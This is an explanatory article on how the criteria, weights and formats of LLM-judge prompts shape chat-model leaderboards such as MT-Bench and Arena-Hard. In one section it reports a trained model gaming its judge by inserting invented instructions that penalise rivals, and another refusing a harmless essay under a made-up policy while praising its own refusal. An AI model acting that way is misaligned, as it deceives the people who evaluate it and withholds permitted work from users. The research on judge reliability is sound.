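# How the criteria in LLM-judge prompts change the ranking of chat models

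## How a judge's criteria become a ranking of chat models

Chat models answer open-ended requests, such as drafting a letter or explaining a tax rule. These requests have no answer key, so a program cannot mark the answers, and human raters are slow and expensive. Since 2023, many evaluators have used another language model, the judge, to mark them instead. They give the judge a user's request, one or more answers, and written instructions on what makes an answer good. They then use its verdicts to build a leaderboard, which ranks the chat models from best to worst. Each quality named in the instructions, such as helpfulness, accuracy or harmlessness, is a criterion. The rubric is everything in the judge prompt about how to judge: the criteria, their definitions, any weights, and the scale.

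Developers cite these leaderboards as evidence of progress. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) note that many papers on training methods report results only or mainly from benchmarks scored by a judge. Developers also train models with rubrics as the source of reward, and Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey a large body of this work in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. A criterion can therefore shape how models behave as well as where they rank. Feuer and colleagues describe a small fine-tuned model that ranked above GPT-4 on one judge-scored benchmark with answers they call "verbose, didactic, blandly polite".

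### From one request to a verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave LLM judging much of its present form, and its opening example shows each step. A user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model without chat training, lists "increasing the money supply" three times with small variations. Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on conversations, writes a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. The evaluators paste the conversation and both models' answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B, into a judge prompt and send it to GPT-4. GPT-4 returns a short comparison and prefers Vicuna's answer as "more helpful, relevant, and detailed".

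Those words resemble the criteria in the default MT-Bench judge prompt, which include helpfulness, relevance and level of detail. The prompt also lists accuracy, and GPT-4 called Vicuna's answer accurate. But in the paragraph on interest rates, Vicuna wrote that bond purchases push rates up, when they normally push them down. The verdict does not show whether GPT-4 missed the error or noticed it and judged it minor.

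Choosing between two answers in this way is called pairwise judging. Judges tend to favour whichever answer they read first. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. They counted split results as ties. When they tested GPT-4 on pairs of deliberately similar answers, it kept the same choice after the swap in 65% of cases. Judges newer than those of 2023 still have this bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that a model wins 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer comes first.

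In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a mark, commonly from 1 to 10. The MT-Bench score is the average of 160 marks, two for each of 80 two-turn questions. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 7.94, Vicuna-13B 6.39 and LLaMA-13B 2.61. The method scales well because each new model needs only its own marks, whereas fifty models make 1,225 possible pairs. But single marks can miss small differences between good answers, and they depend heavily on which judge gives them.

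Anand measured that dependence with 350,000 pointwise judgments. His yardstick is reliability, the share of the variation in models' scores that reflects stable differences between the models. With one judge and an unlimited supply of questions, reliability approaches

σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model × judge)),

where the first variance comes from real differences among models and the second from a judge's particular leanings toward particular models. More questions do nothing to shrink the second variance; only more judges do. On MT-Bench questions, with a panel of six current judges to estimate these variances, the ceiling for a single judge was 0.80. Under pairwise judging of 11 systems it rose to 0.99. Pairwise judging thus gives the steadier ranking, provided the evaluator deals with the order of the answers.

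In either format, the judge can give an overall verdict, which is a single score or preference that considers all the criteria, or a separate score on each criterion. Zheng and colleagues used the overall verdict, and acknowledged that doing so merged accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number and largely neglected safety. Feuer and colleagues changed a judge prompt to ask for an overall preference and for preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Asking for everything in one call is joint scoring. In isolated scoring, the evaluator sends a separate call for each criterion, with no mention of the others in the prompt.

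### From verdicts to a place on the leaderboard

Each verdict covers only one request, so to rank models, an evaluator repeats the procedure over hundreds of requests and combines the results. Arena-Hard, a benchmark that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, uses 500 requests and compares every model with the same baseline model, originally a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. The judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. Each judgment is on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The evaluator then calculates each model's win rate against the baseline from these judgments and ranks the models by win rate.

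A fixed baseline keeps the arithmetic simple, but two models can swap ranks when the baseline changes, because a judge may prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. When Feuer and colleagues varied the design choices in Arena-Hard one at a time, the baseline and the judge prompt had the largest effects.

Plain win rates mislead when models face different opponents, since 55% against strong models may be worth more than 70% against weak ones. This is the situation on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site's rankings serve as the usual human reference for judge-made leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) sets out why the site relies on the Bradley–Terry model instead of average win rates. The model gives each competitor i a strength θi and assumes that

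P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj))).

Two models of equal strength each have a one-half probability of winning, and the stronger model's probability approaches 1 as the gap widens. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side. This matters because 20.4% of the 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes used in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) were ties. If every model is compared only with the baseline, its strength relative to the baseline is the logarithm of its odds of winning, so ranking by strength gives the same order as ranking by win rate.

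Leaderboards tend to print strengths in Elo points, a unit from chess, though today they often use only the unit and not the chess rating procedure. One unit of θ equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which corresponds to ln 1.5 × 174, or about 70 points. A 75% win rate corresponds to 191 points and a 90% win rate to 382. Chatbot Arena at first used the chess procedure, which adjusts ratings after every game, and *Chatbot Arena* (2024) records the move to Bradley–Terry strengths. *Ranking Unraveled* examines how the Elo procedure can give inconsistent rankings of language models.

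Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs a benchmark called GDPval-AA, for example, which sets models 220 professional tasks. For each comparison, the company draws one judge from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, ties count as half-wins and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fixed at 1600 points. The scale needs a fixed point because the formula contains only differences between strengths. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, Muse Wonder Full second with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1856, each with a margin of about 26 points either way. The order of these three is unsettled, because the 10-point gap between first and third is smaller than that margin and corresponds to an expected win rate of only 51.4%.

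Close results like this are common, and some of the noise in them comes from the judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts changed when the same judge ran again at a high randomness setting, enough to reverse the order of two models within ten points of each other on a 100-question benchmark. Anand collected 53 published win-rate comparisons and found that 70% of the differences were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably. To attribute a change at the top of a leaderboard to a rubric, researchers need to know how often the top changes when the rubric stays the same.

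### Changes in score and changes in order

A judge that becomes stricter by one point on every answer lowers every model's average but leaves the ranking unchanged. In pairwise judging, the extra strictness would have no effect because it applies equally to both answers. A judge that becomes stricter only on long answers may lower the overall average by the same amount and still reorder the models. Both happen in practice. When Artificial Analysis revised the formula behind its AA-Briefcase benchmark, scores shifted but the order largely held. Replacing the judge can disrupt the ranking more. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), based on 14,882 judge calls, distinguishes a uniform shift in scores, which recalibration can correct, from a change in the order of the items. When the order has changed, no formula applied to all the old scores can restore it, so the evaluator has to score the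 items again.

Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose one rubric ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, D, C, E. The two rankings order eight of the ten possible pairs the same way and reverse two, A with B and C with D. Kendall's tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's rho uses the square of the number of places each model moves, so long moves count for more. Here rho is 0.8. If the second rubric had instead moved A from first to third, with the others keeping their order, two pairs would still be reversed and tau would still be 0.6, but rho would be 0.7.

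Li and colleagues compared benchmark rankings of 20 models with Chatbot Arena's ranking from April 2024. Kendall's tau was 0.80 for Arena-Hard and 0.64 for MT-Bench. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so Arena-Hard ordered roughly 19 pairs differently from the human voters, and MT-Bench roughly 34.

Neither number gives more weight to a swap at the top than to one at the bottom, though readers of leaderboards care mostly about the top. A benchmark can also have a high correlation with the human ranking without reliably separating models of similar rank. MT-Bench had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, but its margins of error were so wide that it clearly separated only 22.6% of the model pairs, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

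### The four choices in a rubric

The writer of a judge prompt chooses which criteria to name and how to define, weight, and score them. Each of these choices can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for detail, while model B scores 7 and 8. B leads by 7.5 to 7.0 with equal weights, but A leads by 7.7 to 7.3 if accuracy counts twice, and by 9 to 7 if detail is dropped. Defining detail as "no more than the question needs" instead of "as much as possible" changes the scores themselves, before any weighting. Many prompts state no weights, so the weighting depends on the judge's own habits.

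Designers of an LLM judge choose whether it compares answers in pairs or scores them individually, whether it assesses criteria together or in separate calls, and how finely its rubric divides quality. Chen, Han and colleagues distinguish holistic rubrics, which ask for one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Some benchmarks mix these approaches. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses pass-or-fail items to check whether a model completed its task, and separate pairwise comparisons to judge the quality of its analysis and its presentation. It then combines the three results into one Elo score. A single score like this cannot show whether a model led on one criterion and trailed on another.

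### Changes of meaning and changes of wording

Some edits to a rubric change what the judge measures, such as deleting creativity, adding harmlessness, or telling the judge that one factual error outweighs any amount of polish. The ranking can reasonably change after such an edit, but it may stay the same if the same models lead on both the old and new criteria.

Other edits only reword the question, such as by using a synonym, reordering the criteria, or reversing the scale so that 1 means excellent and 5 means poor. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests the reversed scale. A judge that follows the descriptions should give a different number but otherwise judge as before. If two wordings of the same question produce different verdicts, "the judge is partly measuring the phrasing" (*JudgeSense*, 2026).

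In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this distinction experimentally. Their judges read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then ruled the conduct safe or unsafe. To test wording, the researchers rewrote the policy, had three annotators certify that its force, scope and exceptions were unchanged, and counted how many more verdicts flipped than when an identical prompt was rerun. To test meaning, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one and looked for verdicts that moved from unsafe to safe. Four small judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts under the lenient policy, nearly all in the expected direction. But equivalent rewrites also flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond those expected from reruns. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger judge, equivalent rewrites flipped no more verdicts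 than reruns did.

A judge whose verdicts didn't depend on its instructions would pass the wording test, so the meaning test is also needed. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that a judge can combine any degree of stability with any degree of sensitivity. They edited the text being judged and left the rubric unchanged. Judges that were stable under 94.5% of harmless edits detected only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed the verdict. Judges can also be insensitive to changes in the rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reversing a criterion reversed the verdict in fewer than a third of cases.

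Anyone who edits a rubric has to decide whether an edit changes its meaning or only its wording, which is not always obvious. Weng and colleagues treat replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" as a change in wording, but replacing it with "should avoid" as a change in meaning, because it weakens the rule. They left such decisions to human annotators.

Flipped verdicts don't always change the ranking. If rewording the prompt flips 9% of verdicts at random, a 60% win rate falls to about 58%, and every other win rate moves toward 50% in the same proportion, so the models stay in the same order. But a rewording that makes the judge favor long answers more could flip just as few verdicts and still move models that write long answers above models that write short ones.

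## Which criteria the common judge prompts name

The best-known judge prompts are short. Most list their criteria in a sentence or two and define only a few of them. The table below compares the MT-Bench and Arena-Hard prompts with prompts from three 2026 papers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* uses a judge's scores as the reward for training a chat model. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* uses a judge to score creative writing, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* uses one to compare pairs of short stories.

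| Judge prompt | Criteria named | Safety | Creativity | One verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, general (2023) | helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail | no | yes | yes |
| MT-Bench, maths and reasoning (2023) | correctness, helpfulness | no | no | yes |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, original (2024) | absence of mistakes, helpfulness, relevance, conciseness, creativity and novelty, no important omissions | no | "when needed" | yes |
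| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | same as the original | no | "when needed" | yes |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | same as the original, but the judge writes no answer of its own | no | "when needed" | yes |
| Reward judge for chat training (March 2026) | carrying out the instruction exactly; then helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail, harmlessness | yes | no | yes |
| Creative-writing marks (September 2026) | creativity, relevance, language quality | no | yes | no |
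| Short-story comparison (October 2026) | none; the judge picks the reply that better fulfils the instruction | no | no | yes |

None of these prompts gives numerical weights. Only one mentions harm, and in it harmlessness comes last among the secondary qualities. Seven of the eight call for a single verdict. AlpacaEval, another widely used benchmark, does too, and Chen, Han and colleagues class it with MT-Bench as holistic. HELM Instruct and FLASK instead collect a separate score for each criterion.

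Judge prompts associated with the same benchmark can use different criteria. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* labels its rubric "Arena Hard v2.0", but its judge scores one answer at a time, from 1 to 10, for creativity, relevance and language quality. Under the Arena-Hard prompt for creative writing, the judge compares two answers and considers creativity only "when needed". Criteria can also vary within a single benchmark. Zheng and colleagues wrote a separate MT-Bench prompt for maths and reasoning that leaves out creativity, so creativity counts towards only some of the scores in a model's average.

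### The original Arena-Hard-Auto prompt, step by step

The judge must first write its own answer to the user's request. Zheng and colleagues had found a good reason for this in 2023, when they gave GPT-4 an arithmetic problem about a customer who buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One chat model answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 reached the correct total, $280, when it solved the problem alone. When it judged the two answers, it added 100, 90 and 90, wrote down 295, and declared the second model right.

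They then tested three prompts on ten maths questions, judging each pair of answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. That fell to 6 when it had to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it was given a reference answer. The solve-first prompt also listed two criteria instead of six, which may explain part of the improvement. Current judges are far better at arithmetic, but the answers they judge can still mislead them.

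Next, the judge compares both answers with its own and corrects any mistakes. It then considers whether they are helpful, relevant and concise. Under the prompt's definitions, an answer is helpful if it "correctly responds to the prompt or follows the instructions", relevant if every part of it connects to the request, and concise if it is clear and not wordy.

That definition includes correctness and instruction following in helpfulness, so a factual error can count against an answer twice, as a mistake and as a lack of helpfulness. Because the definition uses the word "or", an answer that follows the requested format but gets the facts wrong can still count as helpful. When an Arena-Hard judge rates one answer as more helpful, the rating may therefore reflect accuracy, instruction following, or general usefulness. The general MT-Bench prompt lists both helpfulness and accuracy but defines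 neither.

The Arena-Hard definition also includes a rule that asking the user for clarification is better than guessing when a request is ambiguous. This rule probably affects few comparisons, because Li and colleagues removed multi-turn conversations and favoured requests with a specific, well-defined output.

The judge considers creativity and novelty only "when needed", and it decides when that is. Li and colleagues published a sample judgment in which the user wanted a melody in the style of a folk tune. The judge called creativity "not particularly applicable" because the task was to follow a tradition, but another judge could reasonably have decided that composing a melody needs creativity.

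The last criterion is whether the answers leave out important information. This criterion tends to conflict with conciseness, because a longer answer usually omits less, and the prompt does not explain how to balance the two. The judge then explains its reasoning and gives its verdict on the five-point scale.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested the effect of removing some of these steps. GPT-4.1 judged the same GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini answers to 500 Arena-Hard v2.0 requests under several sets of instructions. One set asked only for a verdict, without the judge's own answer, the error check or the written reasoning. With this set, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by about 4 points out of 100. The missing reasoning is the most likely cause, because removing it from a different rubric, which never asked the judge for its own answer, lowered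 the score by about 3.5 points.

That other rubric put accuracy first. Technical claims, code and calculations had to be right even if the competing answer was more helpful, though helpfulness and safety remained as constraints. When the judge wrote out its reasoning, switching rubrics changed which answer won, or whether the two tied, on 26.9% of requests, compared with about 20% when Yorke reran either rubric. GPT-4.1 mini's score moved by only half a point, which is within the noise. Its rank varied even between reruns of the standard prompt (11th, 7th and 11th of 28) because several models had almost the same score.

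### Criteria that the prompt leaves out

The original Arena-Hard prompt does not mention safety. Li and colleagues screened offensive content out of the requests, and most of the requests are technical, so few invite an openly harmful answer. But the judge may still apply its own standard for a criterion that the prompt leaves out.

In the folk-tune judgment, the judge preferred GPT-4's melody to GPT-3.5's partly because it was "more detailed", although the prompt names conciseness and not detail. Li and colleagues measured the preference for detail by telling Llama-3.1-70B to explain everything in as much detail as possible. Its average answer grew from 606 to 834 tokens, and its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. The final step of the prompt may justify some of that gain, since a detailed answer leaves out less.

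A preference for formatting is harder to justify, because the prompt never mentions it. When the researchers told a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash never to use markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists, its score fell from 78.6 to 61.7. Its answers also became about a fifth shorter, so formatting may not account for the whole fall. The judge in both tests was GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, and newer judges may respond differently.

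Feuer and colleagues call the preferences written into a judge prompt "explicit bias" and the judge's own preferences "implicit bias". They argue that a benchmark should make as many of its preferences explicit as possible. But some prompts leave the list of criteria open. The MT-Bench prompt tells the judge to consider "factors such as" the six criteria, and the list for the 2026 reward judge ends in "etc." When Feuer and colleagues replaced the Arena-Hard prompt, they defined each of their five criteria and told the judge not to use any others.

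Suppose a user asks for a command that deletes old customer records from a database. Answer A gives a single command that works immediately and a neat way to run it every night, but doesn't mention a backup or a trial run. Answer B gives plain, correct steps for backing up the database, counting the matching records, and then deleting them.

Under the Arena-Hard prompt, A has a good case because it does what the user asked and is shorter. B's case depends on the last step, where the judge may count a warning about backups as important missing information. The judge is more likely to do this if its own answer included a backup. Safety can therefore decide the comparison even though the prompt doesn't mention it, but a judge that ignored the risk would still have followed its instructions. The general MT-Bench prompt could help A further if the judge rates the nightly schedule as creative,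 or help B if the judge rewards the extra detail. If the prompt named safety, the judge would at least have to consider the danger of losing the data.

What a judge prompt leaves out can also move a model far up the ranking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) that was trained to win a judge's comparisons and learned to add invented user instructions to its answers. In one case, the user wanted a Python script that takes screenshots from a video. The model wrote a script, then added formatting rules that only its own answer met. GPT-4.1, judging with the Arena-Hard prompt, followed those rules in its own answer and marked the other model down for ignoring them. The Llama model scored 86.2% on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%.

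The Arena-Hard prompt does not warn the judge about answers written to manipulate it. The researchers' own judge prompts do, but a judge may still fail to recognise a quality that its prompt tells it to look for. For example, another of their trained models refused to write a harmless essay about personal habits, cited an invented policy against essays, and praised its own refusal. Despite the warning, the judge found nothing adversarial in this and gave the response 9, the highest possible mark.

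### One rubric for every request, or a checklist for each

Apart from MT-Bench's special prompt for maths and reasoning, each benchmark prompt in the table serves a whole set of requests. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat a reusable rubric of this kind as part of the measuring instrument. They write the evaluator as

M(p, x) = J(p, x; r),

where J is the judge model, r the rubric, p the request and x the answer. The same judge with two different rubrics is two different evaluators, so scores from one do not carry over to the other.

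A fixed rubric applies the same written standard to every model on every request, but any flaw in it also affects every comparison. Roy and colleagues give the example of a shop that allows 30 days for returning electronics. A chat model invents a 60-day limit and explains it fluently. A judge told to reward answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear" may give that answer a high mark, because those criteria don't specifically tell it to check the return period.

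General criteria may also favour the qualities that answers on all subjects share. Feuer and colleagues argue that this gives style an advantage. When they replaced the Arena-Hard requests with questions from non-technical forums such as AskHistorians, the ranking hardly changed. They mainly tested fine-tuned versions of one small Llama model, and these versions may differ more in style than in knowledge.

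Among stronger and more varied models, the subject of the prompts can greatly affect the ranking. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, o3-mini at high reasoning effort scored 66.1% and DeepSeek-R1 48.5%. On creative writing, DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2% and o3-mini 55.5%. Scores can't be compared across the two sets because their baseline models differ, but the order of the two models reversed even though the judge prompts name the same criteria. Different rankings on two leaderboards therefore don't prove that their rubrics reward different things.

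The alternative is to write criteria for each request. HealthBench, a benchmark of conversations about health, has criteria for each conversation, which the judge marks as met or not met. WildBench, which uses difficult requests from real users, also gives its judge a checklist for each task. For the shop, one item could be "states that customers must return electronics within 30 days", and an answer with the invented limit would fail it.

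A language model can also write the checklist. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, one prompt has a model turn general rules and a user's request into a numbered list of criteria, and a second prompt gives that list to the judge. To compare chat models fairly, evaluators have to settle the list before they judge any answers. If they generated a new list for each chat model, they would be judging the models by different criteria.

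When each request has a fixed checklist, the judge applies the same criteria to both models on that request. Their overall scores are harder to interpret, because the criteria differ between requests and the averaging method sets their weights. Suppose one request has 4 checklist items about safety and another has 10 about facts. Model A meets 2 of the safety items and 9 of the factual ones, while model B meets 4 and 7. If the evaluator pools all the items, both models score 11 out of 14. If the evaluator scores each request separately and averages the results, A gets 70% and B gets 85%. Each safety item then counts two and a half times as much as each factual item, only because the safety checklist is shorter.

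A judge that only ticks checklist items also can't give direct credit for meeting a criterion that the evaluator left out. If the checklist doesn't include a backup, the judge can't directly credit the database answer for starting with one, though a judge that gives an overall verdict could still reward it.

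## How much each criterion weighs in the overall verdict

An evaluator who has a separate score for each criterion must combine the scores, usually as a weighted sum. Anyone who knows the formula can then check whether other weights would change the ranking. A judge that gives only an overall verdict also weighs the criteria against each other, but it doesn't report the weights, so researchers have to infer them from its choices. A criterion's implicit weight is its actual influence on those choices, regardless of the prompt's instructions.

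### When other weights would change the order

Suppose model A has average scores a₁, a₂, …, aK on K criteria, model B has b₁, b₂, …, bK, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. A ranks above B when

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wK(aK − bK) > 0.

If model A scores at least as high as model B on every criterion and higher on at least one, no term in this sum is negative and at least one is positive, so A stays ahead under any positive weights. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if each scores higher than the other on at least one criterion.

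Suppose model A scores 4.6 for helpfulness and 3.8 for creativity, while model B scores 4.2 for helpfulness and 4.7 for creativity. A leads by 0.4 on helpfulness and trails by 0.9 on creativity. If creativity has weight w and helpfulness has weight 1 − w, A ranks first when 0.4(1 − w) > 0.9w, or w < 0.4/1.3 ≈ 0.31. A therefore leads by 4.44 to 4.30 with a creativity weight of 0.2, but B leads by 4.45 to 4.20 with equal weights. An evaluator could publish this threshold with the ranking so that readers who care little about creativity know that A suits them better.

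A model C that scored 4.3 on both criteria would beat A only if creativity weighed more than 0.375, and B only if it weighed less than 0.2, so no weights would put C first. But if the evaluator ranked models by their weakest criterion, C would win, because A's lowest score is 3.8 and B's is 4.2. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, discuss this property of weighted sums in university league tables and other composite indices. Critics of such indices object that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. An evaluator therefore has to choose whether to add scores up at all, as well as which weights to use.

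Some benchmark developers have recomputed their rankings with other weights. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) scores how far models shift their register when the prompt changes. It combines several measures, with weights that its developers set by judgment. Equal weights gave a ranking close to the published one (Kendall's tau 0.929), and the same four models stayed on top under every combination they tried. The order within the top three depended on the weights. DeepSeek-V3.2 came first under the published formula, but ranking by one of the measures alone put Gemma-3-27B first.

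*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reports a similar result for a Korean writing rubric with three dimensions, worth 40, 10 and 50 points. When the researchers weighted the dimensions equally, two of the four language models, Solar and Llama 3.1, swapped places, but all four still scored above the students.

*BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment banking tasks, reports a more systematic check. Experienced bankers agreed on a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10 for each criterion. The paper recomputes the leaderboard with flatter weights (1, 2, 4 and 6) and steeper ones (1, 9, 25 and 100), then triples the weight of each category of criteria in turn. Such checks need no new judge calls because they reuse the stored scores for each criterion, but they are impossible when the judge has returned only an overall verdict.

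### Rules that put one criterion first

Some evaluators don't want strength on one criterion to make up for failure on another. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) says a judge should first check whether each answer follows the user's instructions, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and compare style only if both answers pass both checks. The paper's example is the question "What is the capital of Spain?" The answer "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. A clumsy answer that says Madrid should beat a polished one that says Barcelona.

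Tan and colleagues put style last because they regard it as a matter of taste and the other two criteria as objective. They also argue that on hard questions, hurried human raters favour answers that are longer or sound more plausible. To test judges, they collected 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so that style would offer few clues about which was correct. GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, did only slightly better than guessing. Even a judge that weighs the criteria correctly can pick the wrong answer if it can't tell which one is correct.

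A weighted sum can reproduce a priority rule, under which lower criteria only break ties, if the marks are whole numbers. With three criteria marked from 1 to 10 and weighted 100, 10 and 1, an extra point on the first criterion adds 100, while the largest possible lead on the other two adds only 99. But averages over hundreds of requests are rarely whole numbers. A lead on the first criterion can then be arbitrarily small, so no fixed weights can guarantee that it outweighs the other two.

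Tiny leads are also a problem for the priority rule. If it is applied strictly to averages, a model with 4.61 for helpfulness ranks above one with 4.60, no matter how much worse the first does on the other criteria. The evaluator could count small differences as ties, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose X scores 4.6 for helpfulness and 3 for creativity, Y scores 4.4 and 4, and Z scores 4.2 and 5. If differences in helpfulness below 0.3 count as ties, Y beats X on creativity, Z beats Y on creativity, and X beats Z on helpfulness. Treating the higher-priority criteria as pass or fail, as in the Spanish example, avoids the cycle.

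Many judge prompts emphasise some criteria in words instead of assigning weights or strict priorities. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) starts from a prompt with six general qualities, including accuracy and creativity, and adds one sentence for each type of request. The maths sentence is an instruction to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. The judge still has to decide how much creativity counts in a maths answer.

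### Style and the overall verdict on Arena-Hard

If a prompt lists criteria without ranking them, one might expect a judge to treat them equally. In 2024, Feuer and colleagues tested this with their rewritten Arena-Hard-Auto prompt, which defined its five criteria in this order:

1. Correctness: the facts are right and the answer follows all instructions, including those on format.
2. Completeness: the answer has all the information that its audience needs to understand it.
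3. Safety: if a full answer would break the law or could hurt someone, the assistant responds only to the safe parts of the request.
4. Conciseness: the answer doesn't ramble or include unnecessary details.
5. Style: the vocabulary and sentences are varied, the writing is creative and not formulaic, and the tone is friendly unless the user wants something else.

The judge compared the two answers on each criterion, with a short justification, and then gave its overall verdict in the same reply. The prompt told it not to mix criteria, not to favour longer answers, and to choose a tie when in doubt.

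The models were mostly fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, along with several GPT models, the untuned Llama-3 base model and OPT-125M, a very small, older model. The baseline was GPT-4-0314. To see whether the results depended on the judge, Feuer and colleagues used four: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. The table gives the average correlation across the four judges. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves instead of the ranks, and is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

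| Criterion | Pearson correlation with overall score | Spearman correlation | Standard deviation across judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.040 |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.906 | 0.079 |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.827 | 0.147 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.097 | 0.128 |

The style ranking and the overall ranking were identical for every judge. Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges reweight the criteria they receive, "all but ignoring some and emphasizing others".

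In a second experiment, they introduced one kind of fault throughout their best-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge the answers again. The loss is the percentage by which the model's score fell.

| Fault | How the researchers introduced it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | GPT-4o mini rewrote each answer with as few different words as possible | 8% |
| Wrong | The researchers changed one important fact in each answer | 13% |
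| Concise | GPT-4o mini shortened each answer as much as it could | 63% |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o mini rewrote each answer in a rude, jeering tone | 96% |

Sarcasm reduced the model's score almost to zero, while a false statement in every answer reduced it by about an eighth. Feuer and colleagues point out that a wrong answer seriously violates honesty, while sarcasm is only a minor failure of helpfulness.

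In tests of Arena-Hard's design, changing the judge prompt made far more difference than letting the judge skip its own answer or judge each pair in only one order. Judges therefore respond to the rubric, even if they don't weigh its criteria as its author expected.

### Why correlation is a poor measure of weight

The correlation of 0.999 shows that style scores and overall scores rose and fell together. It is tempting to conclude that style determined the verdicts, but Paruolo and colleagues show how misleading such a conclusion can be. In their example, a university dean rates staff by the plain average of three scores, for publications, teaching and administration, all with the same spread. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation with the average is then

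1 / (3 + 2 × 0.7) = 0.227 for publications, and

(1 + 0.7)² / (3 + 2 × 0.7) = 0.657 for teaching and for administration.

Teaching, publications and administration have equal weight in the average, but judging by these figures, teaching counts almost three times as much as publications. If the dean dropped teaching from the average, its squared correlation with the result would still be 0.245, because people who teach well also tend to do well at administration.

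The criteria in the Arena-Hard experiment overlapped in the same way. Feuer and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, looking for a few underlying quantities that explain why scores move together. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on the same quantity, with loadings between 0.81 and 0.84 out of a maximum of 1. Style could therefore correlate highly with the overall verdict even if the judge based that verdict only on correctness and completeness. The choice of models may have added to the overlap, because a model as weak as OPT-125M does badly on almost everything.

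Conversely, a criterion on which the models hardly differ can have a low correlation with the overall verdict even when it has the same weight as the others. In another version of the dean's example, the three scores are unrelated and equally weighted, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two scores have a variance of 1. The squared correlations are then 0.778 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others. Most models in the Arena-Hard experiment had almost the same safety score, so safety's lower correlation is weak evidence of how the judges would treat a dangerous answer.

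The format of the reply offers another explanation. The judge gave its verdict on style immediately before its overall verdict, and may have repeated it. Or it may have formed an overall preference first and then scored each criterion to match, which is the halo effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a criterion's score can depend on its place in the list. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by shuffling the criteria and asking for the overall verdict in a separate call.

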